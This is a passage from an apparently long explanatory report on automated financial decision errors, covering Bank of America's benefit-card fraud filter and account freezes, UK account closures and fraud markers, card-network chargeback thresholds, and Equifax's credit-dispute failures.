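The bank also applied the filter to disputes it had already settled, reversing more than 11,000 refunds to Californians that it had investigated and made permanent. One of these was Chong's $1,000 refund. The bank froze his account for six days, then took back the money, which left him with a negative balance that used up his next benefit payments. It returned the money in December, after he had sued.

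The filter rejected all 11,000 of those disputes after the bank's investigators had accepted them. Some of the investigators' decisions were probably wrong, since criminals were filing false reports, but with so many disagreements the bank should have reviewed a few hundred files to find out which method was at fault. Instead, it assumed the investigators were wrong, and until at least December 2021 it corrected these reversals only when the customer asked.

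### How a freeze multiplied the loss

A rejected dispute cost the customer the stolen money. A freeze also put the remaining balance out of reach, and the bank refused new benefit payments into the account. The amount withheld therefore grew every fortnight:

money out of reach = balance at the freeze + benefit per fortnight × fortnights frozen

Lindsay McClure lost $1,003 to a thief. When Bank of America froze her account on 17 December 2020, she had $229 in it and was receiving about $660 a fortnight in benefits. The freeze lasted 55 days. If her benefit continued at that rate, she lost access to about $2,800, including the $229, which was almost three times what the thief took. The bank refunded the $1,003 in late January, but paid it into the frozen account, where she couldn't use it for another two weeks.

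People whose money was frozen suffered losses that reopening the account does not reverse. They missed utility payments and ran up late fees, and the CFPB also reports evictions, foreclosures and repossessed cars.

Because of a technical fault, the filter rejected disputes from 4 October to 2 December without freezing the accounts as the bank had intended it to. After discovering the fault, the bank froze these accounts on or about 17 December, except those where it had reversed its decision or was reconsidering it. McClure found out three days later, when a drive-through restaurant declined her card. The bank's letter about the freeze was dated 1 February. The bank froze the backlog of accounts in about a day but required each customer to apply separately to have a freeze lifted.

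### The way back

Californians could report a theft only by telephone. Branch staff turned them away, and the website did not accept reports. From May to July 2020, callers across the country waited nearly two hours on average to reach the team that could take a report. From September to December, with the filter running, they still waited more than an hour. According to an expert for the cardholders, the average wait at 214 other call centres that year was 1.25 minutes. Azuri Moon spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days before he could report that $1,800 was missing.

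Lifting a freeze was even harder, because the bank generally required Californians to verify their identity again with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which decides who is entitled to benefits. In July 2020 the EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. If every call had an independent 1% chance of success, a person would need 100 calls on average. The bank was in constant contact with the EDD that summer but did not tell it about the filter in advance.

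Bank employees made matters worse by giving customers wrong information. They told some that the EDD had ordered the freeze. After the bank reversed Stephanie Moore's refund of $1,482.13, employees told her on one call that the EDD had taken the money back and on another that it was a glitch.

Until 18 March 2021, the bank waived the rule about going through the EDD only for people whose complaints of particular hardship reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the press. Publicity could also lead to refunds. Diane Davis, who had lost $7,000, got her money back after ABC7 News contacted the bank about her. McClure and another cardholder, Roland Oosthuizen, sued on 26 January 2021, and the bank's letters refunding them were dated the next day. Oosthuizen had sent evidence in November that he was at work during some of the withdrawals. A few people succeeded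 just by calling repeatedly.

The bank treated these complaints as separate hardship cases, much as Australian officials treated each tribunal ruling as a problem with one file. If the executives had looked for what the complaints had in common, they could have quickly traced them to the filter.

### Did the fraud justify the filter?

Criminals stole more than $32 billion in unemployment benefits in California, according to the bank's evidence. Some claimed benefits under other people's names, spent the money, and then reported their own spending as theft to collect it twice. The CFPB accepts in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that a significant number did this. Provisional credit made the scheme attractive because a criminal could withdraw the money before the bank decided the dispute.

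No published figure shows how many of the rejected disputes were honest. The CFPB's count of 188,000 rejected disputes comes from "affected consumers", whom its order defines as people whose disputes the filter rejected incorrectly. Taken literally, that means all 188,000 rejections were wrongful, and any correct rejections would be additional. But the order also denies redress to affected consumers if a state later finds they should never have received benefits, so the group evidently could include some criminals.

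According to ABC7 News, the bank received about 250,000 fraud claims on its California cards during the pandemic and rejected 150,000. About 27,000 cardholders appealed, and 15,000 of them got refunds. If each cardholder made one claim and every appeal was decided correctly, between 10% and 92% of the rejections were wrong. The low figure counts only the 15,000 people who got refunds, and the high figure counts everyone except the 12,000 whose appeals failed. The bank admitted that it had turned down many legitimate cardholders.

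The bank could have used identity checks to catch impostors, the criminals who worried it most. Rejecting every dispute might have been defensible if most were false and the only alternative had been to pay them all. Identity checks won't catch a genuine cardholder who lies about a withdrawal, or an impostor with good forged documents, so the bank would still have needed to investigate some disputes. But the checks would have let many honest people keep using their accounts in the meantime.

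The bank could probably have handled the volume as well, given time. If each of the 188,000 disputes had taken an investigator three hours at $30 an hour, the work would have cost about $17 million, less than a tenth of the fines the bank later paid, and occupied about 450 people for the 36 weeks. The bank could not have recruited and trained 450 investigators in a week, so there was a case for some kind of stopgap in September 2020, but there was little excuse for still using it by the following spring.

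The bank had only a weak financial incentive to resolve disputes quickly. California paid it nothing to run the programme, and the bank earned its money from transaction fees and other income on the cards, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. Investigators and the refunds they approved would have added to its costs.

### From freeze to block

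On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with what it called blocks. A blocked card still allowed no transactions, but customers could now get it released by proving their identity to the bank, without going through the EDD. People whom the bank had not investigated still had to prove their identity, and the filter kept rejecting their disputes.

The change did not help everyone quickly. The bank converted the accounts of Moon, Candace Koole and Vanessa Rivera from frozen to blocked on the first day, but released them 18 to 33 days later, after the cardholders' lawyers had filed a combined complaint. Customers could lift a block, but that was of little use to these three, who learned of the conversion only from documents the bank produced in the lawsuit.

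In May, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found a strong likelihood that the bank was breaking the law through a "faulty screening process". Courts don't usually treat lost money as irreparable harm, since a later payment can replace it, but he reasoned in the *Order re Preliminary Injunction* that people living hand to mouth may go hungry or lose their homes before the payment comes. He also wanted the bank to remain free to freeze the accounts of likely criminals, so he sent both sides to work out the details with another judge.

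The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) barred Bank of America from using its fraud filter's results to decide disputes or freeze accounts. The bank had to reopen the claims it had rejected because of the filter and never investigated. It also had to write to people with blocked cards explaining how to unblock them, and staff its phone lines so that callers waited no more than five minutes on average, 90% of the time.

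The injunction also addressed the bank's concern about paying criminals. For the reopened claims, the bank owed provisional credit only after the cardholder proved their identity. It could still act on information from law enforcement, or on suspicious facts about a particular cardholder that it had found independently of the dispute. These terms kept most of the protection the bank could reasonably have wanted from the filter, and they would have worked just as well in September.

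The bank stopped using the filter on 8 June 2021. The injunction protected only Californians, but the CFPB gives the same end date for the whole country.

### A refund, a lump sum and an optional review

The CFPB's order came 13 months later and mainly added redress. The bank had to refund the disputed money it had wrongly refused to return, and pay each person a lump sum for the financial harm caused by the time their account was frozen or blocked. Anyone whose losses exceeded the lump sum could submit evidence to an independent administrator and ask for more.

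Bank of America had to identify the people it owed, including former customers. If a payment came back or a cheque went uncashed, it had to keep looking for a current address for 360 days. This avoids two problems that arose elsewhere. Australians had to register for a fixed payment under the second Robodebt settlement, and most did not, while HMRC mainly compensated families who complained. Only Bank of America customers seeking more than the lump sum had to provide evidence, which keeps the number of individual reviews down.

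The lump sum's fairness depends on its formula, which the bank proposed subject to the CFPB's approval. The class-action judge's description of the redress plan is mostly redacted. A flat payment for each day of a freeze would pay a person with savings the same daily amount as a person facing eviction. The individual review exists for people facing harm like eviction, who may also be the least able to gather receipts.

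The CFPB barred the bank from requiring anyone to give up legal rights in return for payment. Otherwise, the bank could have escaped the class action by offering modest sums to people who badly needed cash. The bank also could not use the CFPB's $100 million fine to reduce any damages a court might award. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it a further $125 million.

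Only the fines have firm totals. The CFPB estimated in 2022 that redress would reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and the review process was still running in October 2024, four years after the filter's launch. In March 2026 the bank told the court that all members of the class action had been "fully compensated for their claim amounts", which covers the stolen money but not necessarily the consequences of losing it.

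### The class action

A central dispute in the class action is now whether a late refund settles a customer's claim. The Act allows courts to award three times a customer's actual damages in some circumstances. The bank argues that customers who have been refunded have no actual damages. If that is right, a bank could reject every dispute, repay people only when a court or regulator insists, and owe them nothing extra under this part of the law. The bank also argues that the class includes criminals, who would share in any award.

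In June 2025, Judge Gonzalo Curiel certified five classes of Californians. The judge in the Michigan federal lawsuit refused to let claimants proceed as a class, but the rule in Curiel's case was simpler because the first indicator had rejected every cash-machine dispute in the same way. The classes exclude people the bank identified as ineligible or fraudulent during its redress work. An appeals court declined to hear the bank's challenge to certification, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action* (2025). The bank challenged certification again in June 2026, citing new evidence of benefit fraud, according to Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026).

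On 18 August 2026 Curiel rejected most of the bank's request to decide the case without a trial. More than 100,000 people can now pursue their main claims, including those for triple and punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, an account by Altshuler Berzon, one of the firms representing them. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) also reports the ruling. Curiel found enough evidence for a trial on whether the bank had acted with malice, but did not find that it had. A separate case by 123 Nevada cardholders, who want to represent others in the state, is also going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

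### The regulator since 2025

The CFPB may find it harder to bring such a case today. The Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff, but a federal appeals court blocked the attempt (Berry, June 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The court also declined to immediately approve a plan to lay off around half of the remaining workforce, leaving a trial judge to review it first (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). In July, under an agreement between the agency and its union, the judge put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The president's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

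Even if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps its staff, they may not pursue this kind of case. On 1 December 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report on significant changes to the bureau's priorities and workforce. In *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November's Landslide Victory* (2026), Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees the bureau, cite the report as evidence that the administration is harming consumers.

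Private lawyers obtained the injunction that ended the filter, so a weaker CFPB would not have kept it running any longer. But a weaker CFPB would have affected redress, because the injunction covered one state, while the agency's order covered all 12 states and required payments to people who had never hired a lawyer or filed a complaint. The order is due to last until at least July 2027, but the CFPB can waive or end it sooner.

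## Closed bank accounts, merchant terminations and shared fraud lists

Bank of America's customers could hope to get a frozen account back, but a bank can also close an account permanently. Other firms may then refuse the customer for years because of a shared record. British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024–25, or about 8,700 a week. Nobody has traced these closures to a single faulty rule. More than 200 firms made the decisions, and banks say little about how they decide, so outsiders don't know how many closures were wrongful.

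### From an alert to a closed account

In December 2025 a customer of a New Zealand bank sold an identification card for $50. The buyer then complained to the bank and asked for a refund. The seller, called James in the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026), said the buyer had simply changed his mind. The bank suspected fraud and froze the account. James sent screenshots of his emails with the buyer, but the bank said it could not verify the information it needed, and closed the account in late February. James said the freeze had disrupted his benefit payments and that he had trouble banking elsewhere. The ombudsman found that the bank had acted fairly. The bank had relied on reasonable grounds for suspicion, a much lower standard than proof that James had cheated anyone.

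A buyer's complaint started that case, but banks also use software to look for suspicious customers. It scans their profiles and transactions, compares them with other data and flags possible money laundering. Staff then review the alerts. A compliance chief at a French bank estimates that 17,000 to 20,000 people do this work in Paris alone, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*

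If the activity still looks suspicious after review, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. In the United States, a common reason for a report is a cash transaction just under $10,000, because the customer may be trying to avoid the separate report that banks file on larger ones. A suspicious activity report does not require the bank to close the account. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that each report counts against the customer, and that banks close accounts after too many reports.

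American law forbids a bank to show a customer a suspicious activity report or confirm that one exists. Britain also makes it an offence to tip off a customer about such a report. Many banks respond by explaining nothing. *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US regulators issued a joint statement in September 2026 saying banks may discuss the facts behind a suspicion as long as they do not disclose the report itself. A bank can therefore ask a customer where a deposit came from. James's bank went further and told him what it suspected, but he still lost his account.

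### Why banks act on weak suspicion

A bank that keeps a launderer as a customer can face fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. If it closes an honest customer's account, it loses only the profit on that account. Let L be the expected cost of keeping a launderer, H the profit lost by closing an honest account, and p the probability that a particular customer is a launderer. Closing the account is cheaper for the bank when

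p × L > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L)

Suppose an honest customer is worth £200 to the bank, and keeping a launderer costs £20,000 on average, including the small chance of a large fine. The bank then saves money on average by closing any account with more than about a 1% chance (200 / 20,200) of belonging to a launderer, even though a customer just above that threshold is about 99% likely to be honest. If a wrongful closure did £2,000 of harm to the customer and the bank had to pay for it, the threshold would rise to about 10%.

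Investigating before closing an account would spare many honest customers, but the most the bank can gain by clearing one is the £200 that the customer is worth to it. For a customer worth £20, even an hour of an investigator's time may cost too much. People with small balances can therefore expect the least checking, although they may have no other money to live on while they look for a new bank.

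Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they don't want to be held responsible if a money-laundering case emerges later.

Banks wrongly flag customers with unusual but lawful habits more often than others. Tim Thomas, a lawyer who handles account closures, says he often sees this with Nigerian clients. Sterling can be hard for them to obtain, so genuine business money may reach Britain through a chain of acquaintances, which looks like money laundering to the receiving bank. Thomas calls this "a degree of racial profiling". A rule that doesn't use nationality could produce the same result by flagging such chains.

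### How many closures, and how many mistakes

The longest British series comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks. Its count for 2016–17 was 45,091. The last two rows of the table below come from the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The complaint figures come from the consumer group Which?, in *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

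| Year | Relationships ended over financial crime | Ombudsman complaints about "de-banking" | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 317,290 | 2,683 | 27% |
| 2023–24 | 408,218 | 3,858 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 453,230 | about 4,000 | not published |

The second column shows how many customer relationships about 243 firms told the FCA they had ended mainly because of financial crime. Newspapers reported these figures as closed accounts, and Which? calls the 2023–24 figure an estimate of 408,000 accounts, but the FCA does not routinely count closed accounts, and one customer may have several. The first year's figure may also be too low, because firms were still setting up their systems and reported on a "best endeavour" basis. From the following year's 72,699, the increase to 2024–25 is about sixfold rather than tenfold. City A.M.'s *Debanking* reports that an FCA spokesperson suggested closer monitoring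 might explain the earlier part of the rise. It also puts these closures at under 0.2% of personal current accounts.

Banks close many more accounts for other reasons, such as disuse. Excluding outliers, firms closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts in the year to June 2023, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*. Eight major banks closed just under 142,000 small-business accounts in one year (City A.M.'s *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*).

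*Locked out*, a Which? investigation by Lipson, gives a narrower count of at least 1,389 new complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service about current account closures in 2022–23. The Ombudsman upheld 25% of them. Complaints about closures involving financial crime or politically exposed people almost trebled in about three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024).

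These reversal rates don't show how many closures were wrongful. In 2023–24 there was about one complaint for every 106 relationships ended, and some complaints were about refused applications or closures unrelated to crime. An upheld complaint doesn't always mean the closure was wrong. In one case the ombudsman accepted the closure but ruled that the bank had no good reason to record the customer as a fraudster. If 5% of the 2024–25 closures were wrongful, they would have affected about 22,700 customers, more than five times the number who complained.

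Published false-alarm rates, such as Swift's 70% to 95% for money-laundering alerts, apply to alerts before staff review them. The error rate for closures should be lower, but no bank's figures show how much lower.

It is also unclear how many closures software decided. AlgorithmWatch investigated the case of Atilio Andrade, who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His first bank denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. After reporters obtained documents describing its automated monitoring, the bank said it did use algorithms but a person always made the final decision. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says banks close accounts only after "extensive review" and consider each case individually. Neither statement gives the time reviewers spend on a case or how often they overrule the software.

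American figures are weaker still. Over three years the CFPB received 8,056 complaints about improperly closed accounts, and some of those customers waited 30 to 60 days for their money. The Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025) suggests the problem could affect millions of people, but that is a guess based on how few people complain. Closures may have increased since. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that banks abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers within a few months, which experts blamed on government immigration policy rather than fraud detection.

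### How one closure reaches other firms

A British bank that closes an account over suspected fraud can also put a marker against the customer in the National Fraud Database, run by the industry body Cifas. Hundreds of banks, lenders, insurers and telecoms companies check the database when someone applies to them. They can still accept an applicant who has a marker, but many refuse. A marker lasts six years and can prevent someone from getting a mortgage or even a phone contract.

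The firm that records a marker does not have to tell the customer, and markers do not appear on credit reports. People may discover one only after several rejected applications, which can lower their credit score. To find out for certain, they have to send Cifas a formal request for their data.

Cifas says its members' reports prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in 2022. It also argues that the ombudsman overturns extremely few cases compared with the 409,000 that members recorded that year. Lipson reports that at least 1,155 complaints mentioned Cifas and that 31% of them, about 360, were upheld. Lipson thinks most markers are correct, which seems plausible, but the small number of successful complaints is poor evidence of this because people can't complain about a marker they don't know exists.

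Redress seldom puts customers back where they were. The ombudsman can have a marker removed, but an upheld complaint about a closure very rarely gets the account reopened. One bank paid a customer £100 after failing to consider that he might himself be a victim of fraud or identity theft. Thomas recalls a client who needed two years to get an entry removed from the database.

American banks report accounts closed for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud to ChexSystems, which generally keeps the records for five years. Federal credit-reporting law covers ChexSystems, so a bank that refuses an applicant because of a ChexSystems report has to say where the information came from. Applicants still have to get a copy and dispute any errors themselves, but this is much better than having to guess that a marker exists.

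A customer can also lose accounts at one bank after another without any shared list, because the next bank's monitoring may be similar and react to the same activity. Andrade's second bank froze his accounts almost as soon as he joined. After months of enquiries, he learned that the bank had labelled his money transfers as currency exchange, which banks consider high-risk.

### Counting disputes against merchants

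Shops that accept cards depend on an *acquirer*, the bank that processes their card payments. Each card network monitors disputes and can charge acquirers when merchants have too many. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) defines the monthly ratio as

chargebacks received this month / Mastercard sales last month

Mastercard classes a merchant as excessive when it reaches both 100 chargebacks a month and a chargeback ratio of 1.5%, and as highly excessive when it reaches both 300 chargebacks and 3% (TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*). The tiers apply automatically and carry fines, according to J.P. Morgan's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Program Guide*.

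Visa calculates a merchant's ratio by adding its fraud reports and disputes and dividing the total by its number of sales, counting only payments made without the card present, such as online purchases. One stolen-card purchase can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute. On 1 April 2026 Visa cut its limit for merchants from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, but the limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month, according to Visa (2025). Repeat offenders pay $8 for each further report or dispute, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment processor Checkout.com. That comes to at least $12,000 in any month over the limit.

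These minimum counts exclude small shops from the networks' own programmes for merchants, but their acquirers can still act against them. Visa also sets limits of 0.5% and 0.7% for an acquirer's whole portfolio, so a shop with a ratio of 1% is within the merchant limit but raises the acquirer's average. Mastercard requires acquirers to set their own thresholds for investigating merchants, low enough to keep the acquirers within the limits of its programmes.

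An acquirer that drops a merchant may also have to report it to MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants. A merchant can be listed if its chargebacks over the previous three months exceeded 1.5% of sales "in that month" and totalled at least $5,000, even if there were fewer than 100 of them.

Suppose a shop sells refurbished cameras for about $850 each. It makes 600 Mastercard sales in December and 200 each in January and February. Six of the December buyers dispute their payments, and all six chargebacks, worth $5,100, arrive in February.

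| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of December sales disputed | 6 / 600 | 1.0% |
| Mastercard's monthly ratio for February | 6 / 200 | 3.0% |
| MATCH test, using one month's sales | 6 / 200 | 3.0% |
| MATCH test, using three months' sales | 6 / 1,000 | 0.6% |

The monthly ratio is three times the true dispute rate because it divides chargebacks from the Christmas rush by sales from a quiet January. The shop's six chargebacks are too few for Mastercard's monitoring programme. Whether the shop qualifies for MATCH depends on how the acquirer reads "in that month". Taken literally, the rule compares three months of chargebacks with one month's sales, which puts the shop over the limit.

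If even one of the six buyers lied, the false claim pushed the shop over the limit, because the other five chargebacks would total only $4,250. Thomas describes scammers who accuse small businesses of fraud to get a refund while keeping expensive goods. The shop can contest such a claim, but Mastercard's monthly ratio counts chargebacks received, justified or not.

The acquirer could keep the shop as a customer. If either side ends the contract and the acquirer believes the shop meets the test, the acquirer must add it to MATCH within five days. The entry lasts five years and can include up to five owners, so starting a new company under the same owner may not help. Every acquirer must search MATCH before taking on a merchant. It may accept a listed merchant, but has reason to be wary.

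Mastercard's rules require an acquirer to tell a listed merchant who added it and why, and to answer a removal request within 30 days. They also forbid acquirers from using the threat of listing to collect debts. But the rules provide for removal only if the listing was an error or the merchant has fixed a data-security failing, so the camera shop could go a year without another dispute and still be on the list.

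Card networks add up disputes against merchants every month to protect the payment system. The agencies behind Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings failed to do the same with complaints. Counting successful appeals against each acquirer's listings in a similar way would help reveal an acquirer that drops honest shops too readily.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Criminals need bank accounts to receive stolen money, and can empty them quickly. Lipson cites more than 200,000 cases in one year of Britons tricked into transferring money to con artists. If a bank had to leave a suspect account running for 90 days, more victims could pay into it. Warning a launderer could also give them time to move money and destroy evidence, and a detailed explanation might teach them how to avoid the next alert. Banks share records because a fraudster expelled by one will otherwise apply to another.

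These are good reasons to freeze a suspect account at once, but weaker reasons to close it permanently before checking, because a freeze already stops the money from moving. The need for secrecy usually fades once an investigation ends, while a marker stays on the database for years. A bank could freeze the account quickly, investigate within a fixed time and add a marker only once it has evidence that the customer was complicit. The ombudsman already expects such evidence, but checks for it only when someone complains.

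### Britain's notice rule

Since 28 April 2026, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) has generally required British payment firms to give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, with reasons specific enough for them to understand the decision, and to explain how to complain. The old rules required two months' notice but did not require reasons.

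The new rule covers only contracts made on or after that date, though firms may choose to extend it to older ones. A customer of twenty years may therefore have less protection than one who joined in May. The first closures with full notice could not take effect until late July, so it is too early to judge the results.

A firm need not give any notice or reasons if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account, or will use it, in connection with a serious crime. It is also exempt if it can't complete its identity and background checks, or if giving notice or reasons would conflict with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off. The FCA's figure of 453,230 closures covers only those where financial crime was the main reason, so the exceptions could apply to many of the people most at risk from a false alarm.

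The exceptions should not cover all of these closures. A bank that closes accounts at a 1% chance of laundering, as in the earlier example, would struggle to show reasonable grounds for suspicion in most cases. It would have to gather better evidence or give the customer 90 days' notice and an explanation. The rule could raise the threshold for closing accounts, but only if the ombudsman or the FCA checks whether banks have the grounds they claim, because a customer who gets no explanation cannot tell which exception the bank relied on.

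As newer contracts replace older ones and banks give reasons to more customers, a criminal who receives no explanation will have more cause to think that the bank suspects him. He can't be certain, because there are other exceptions, but the rule slightly weakens the secrecy it was meant to preserve.

The rule is cheap. It costs businesses an estimated £6.7 million a year, mostly for learning the requirements and rewriting contracts, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on the regulations. Extending it to existing customers would probably add little, since firms have to prepare for the rule anyway.

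### American measures

American banks may explain an account closure but don't have to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to require an explanation, though not one that discloses a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute goes further and wants the confidentiality rules repealed.

The government has concentrated on closures motivated by politics or religion. A rule announced in April 2026 and in effect since 9 June (Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026)) bars two federal regulators from penalising banks over "reputation risk", the fear that a customer will bring bad publicity (OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026)). It also bars them from encouraging banks to close accounts because of a customer's beliefs or lawful but politically disfavoured business (OCC (2026)). The Office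 of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has reported that reputation-risk policies at the biggest banks disadvantaged many customers because of their views (Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk*). The CFPB has promised to act against discriminatory closures, though it may lack the authority (Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*).

Closures over politics or religion may be only a small part of the problem. Reuters reviewed 8,361 complaints about closed accounts and found 35 (0.4%) that contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", according to the Cato Institute. The count could miss cases, since customers who never learned the reason could not mention it in a complaint. The new rule leaves in place the large fines for keeping a money launderer as a customer, so banks still have the same financial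 reason to close accounts on weak suspicion.

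## Credit files and scores: one error copied to many lenders

Credit files cover most American adults, whereas a fraud list names only people whom some firm suspects. Lenders, landlords and employers buy these files, so a wrong entry or a miscalculated score can affect a person's applications to several lenders. In the spring of 2022, a coding fault at Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, changed scores or related data for about four million people in three weeks.

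### From a lender's report to a refusal

Banks, card companies and debt collectors, known in the trade as *furnishers*, report balances and payments to the credit bureaus, which add them to each person's file. When a lender asks for a score, the bureau's software calculates summary figures called *attributes*, such as the age of the oldest account. It then feeds them into a scoring model, such as FICO's, trained on how past borrowers repaid. The lender applies its own rules to the score, usually a minimum, a table of interest rates, or both. All of this can happen without anyone looking at the file.

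A few points can matter a good deal, depending on how the lender uses the score. Suppose a lender changes its interest rate every 20 points and applicants are spread evenly within each band. For any drop smaller than the band,

share of applicants pushed into a worse band = points lost / width of the band

so losing 10 points moves half of them to a worse rate. With a single cut-off for refusal, the same 10 points hurt only those who were less than 10 points above it. If scores are spread evenly over 300 points, that is about 3% of applicants. A small error in scores will therefore mostly show up as higher prices, which are harder to notice than refusals.

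When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, American law requires it to name the bureau and give its main reasons. The applicant can then get a free copy of the file. A borrower approved at a worse rate may learn much less, because lenders can generally meet their duty by sending every applicant their score and some standard information. The borrower can't tell from the score alone whether an error lowered it by 10 points.

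### How a dispute becomes a code

Someone who finds an error in their file can dispute it, and the bureau must reinvestigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. In January 2025 the CFPB issued an order against the company, citing failures in this process since at least October 2017. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting the findings.

Suppose a man writes to a credit bureau that a $900 debt in his file belongs to someone with the same name, and encloses a letter from the original creditor. An agent at the bureau fills in a dispute form with one or two numeric codes, perhaps one meaning that the account isn't his, and may add a few words. The bureau sends the form and the letter to the debt collector through e-OSCAR, a shared industry system. If the collector only checks the name on the form against its own records, the names will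 match, so it will send back a two-digit code confirming the debt, and the bureau will leave the entry in his file.

According to the CFPB, in the vast majority of disputes Equifax did no review and accepted the answer of the company that had supplied the data, even when the customer's documents contradicted it. Customers who filed online could choose only from descriptions that matched less than a quarter of the available dispute codes, and agents did not look at most of the documents that customers uploaded. Equifax also used unpublished criteria to reject reliable documents that lacked details such as a full account number.

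An error could return even after a consumer had won a dispute over it. If a collector sold the debt, the new owner could report it again, and Equifax's software often failed to recognise it as an entry it had already deleted. In some result letters, Equifax said both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted it. In about 250,000 others, it said an investigation was still going on when it had finished.

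When Equifax handled a dispute, it had no process for considering whether the furnisher had a wider problem. If a collector had loaded a thousand debts under the wrong names, Equifax would have asked that same collector about each one separately. A two-digit code has no room for a remark like the one Michigan's judges wrote down, that the software was at fault.

### Disputes sent in bulk

The bureau has reason to be suspicious of people who keep writing, because some credit-repair companies charge customers to dispute negative entries in bulk, whether or not the entries are wrong. These disputes can remove even accurate entries. The CFPB found that when Equifax missed its deadlines, it sometimes deleted accounts regardless of whether the furnisher had confirmed them.

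Equifax presumed further disputes to be frivolous if someone sent more than two about the same item within 90 days without new information. But people may have to write repeatedly because a correction failed or a deleted debt came back. If they are as likely to meet the rule's criteria as a credit-repair company's customers, the rule has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Bank of America's PIN indicator, and cannot help tell the two groups apart. The CFPB found that Equifax had recognised internally that it could not identify people whose errors had persisted or returned, and had not paid to fix the problem.

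Form letters also make complaint totals hard to interpret. More than four in five complaints the CFPB received in 2024 were about credit reporting, and a rise could come from more errors, more form letters or both. Counting repeat disputes against each furnisher would be more useful, because a form-letter campaign should raise the counts for many furnishers at once, while one firm's bad data would mainly raise its own.

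Checking every dispute by hand would be expensive, but not absurdly so. At ten minutes each, 765,000 disputes a month would occupy about 800 people full-time and, at $30 an hour, cost about $46 million a year. Most disputes would need less time if software picked out the ones where the documents and the furnisher's answer disagree.

### How many files are wrong

The best measurement of credit report errors dates from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study ordered by Congress. Participants looked for mistakes in their reports and disputed those that might affect their credit. FICO rescored the reports, and researchers compared the files before and after. *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (Claims Journal, 2013) reports that 26% of participants found a mistake in one of their three reports and 21% got a change made. For about 5%, the score changed enough to affect how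 risky a lender might consider them. Among 200 million people with files, 5% would be ten million.

Some sources give lower figures, largely because they count something else. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout on the Utah legislature's website, cites the same study but reports that 2.2% of reports had an error that could change the price of a loan. This is consistent with 5% of people having such an error, because each person has three reports. The 2.2% figure is the better guide to the risk when a lender buys a single report. The handout also cites a 2011 study by the research group PERC, in which fewer than 1% of reports had a correction that raised the score by 25 points or more. That figure leaves out smaller corrections that could still move someone into a different price band.

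None of these studies could directly determine whether a disputed entry was accurate. Errors stayed hidden when a bureau wrongly sided with a furnisher, and accurate entries looked like errors when a bureau deleted them because time ran out. In the FTC's 2015 follow-up, most people whose disputes had not been resolved still believed that something in their report was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but given what the CFPB later found about Equifax's reinvestigations, the bureau's refusal to change an entry is poor evidence that they were.

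The 2015 report was the last in the series that Congress had required. The CFPB's order counts particular faults but gives no new overall rate. In March 2022, a coding error separate from the fault in the scores duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November, and found 10,000 more, some dating back to January 2020.

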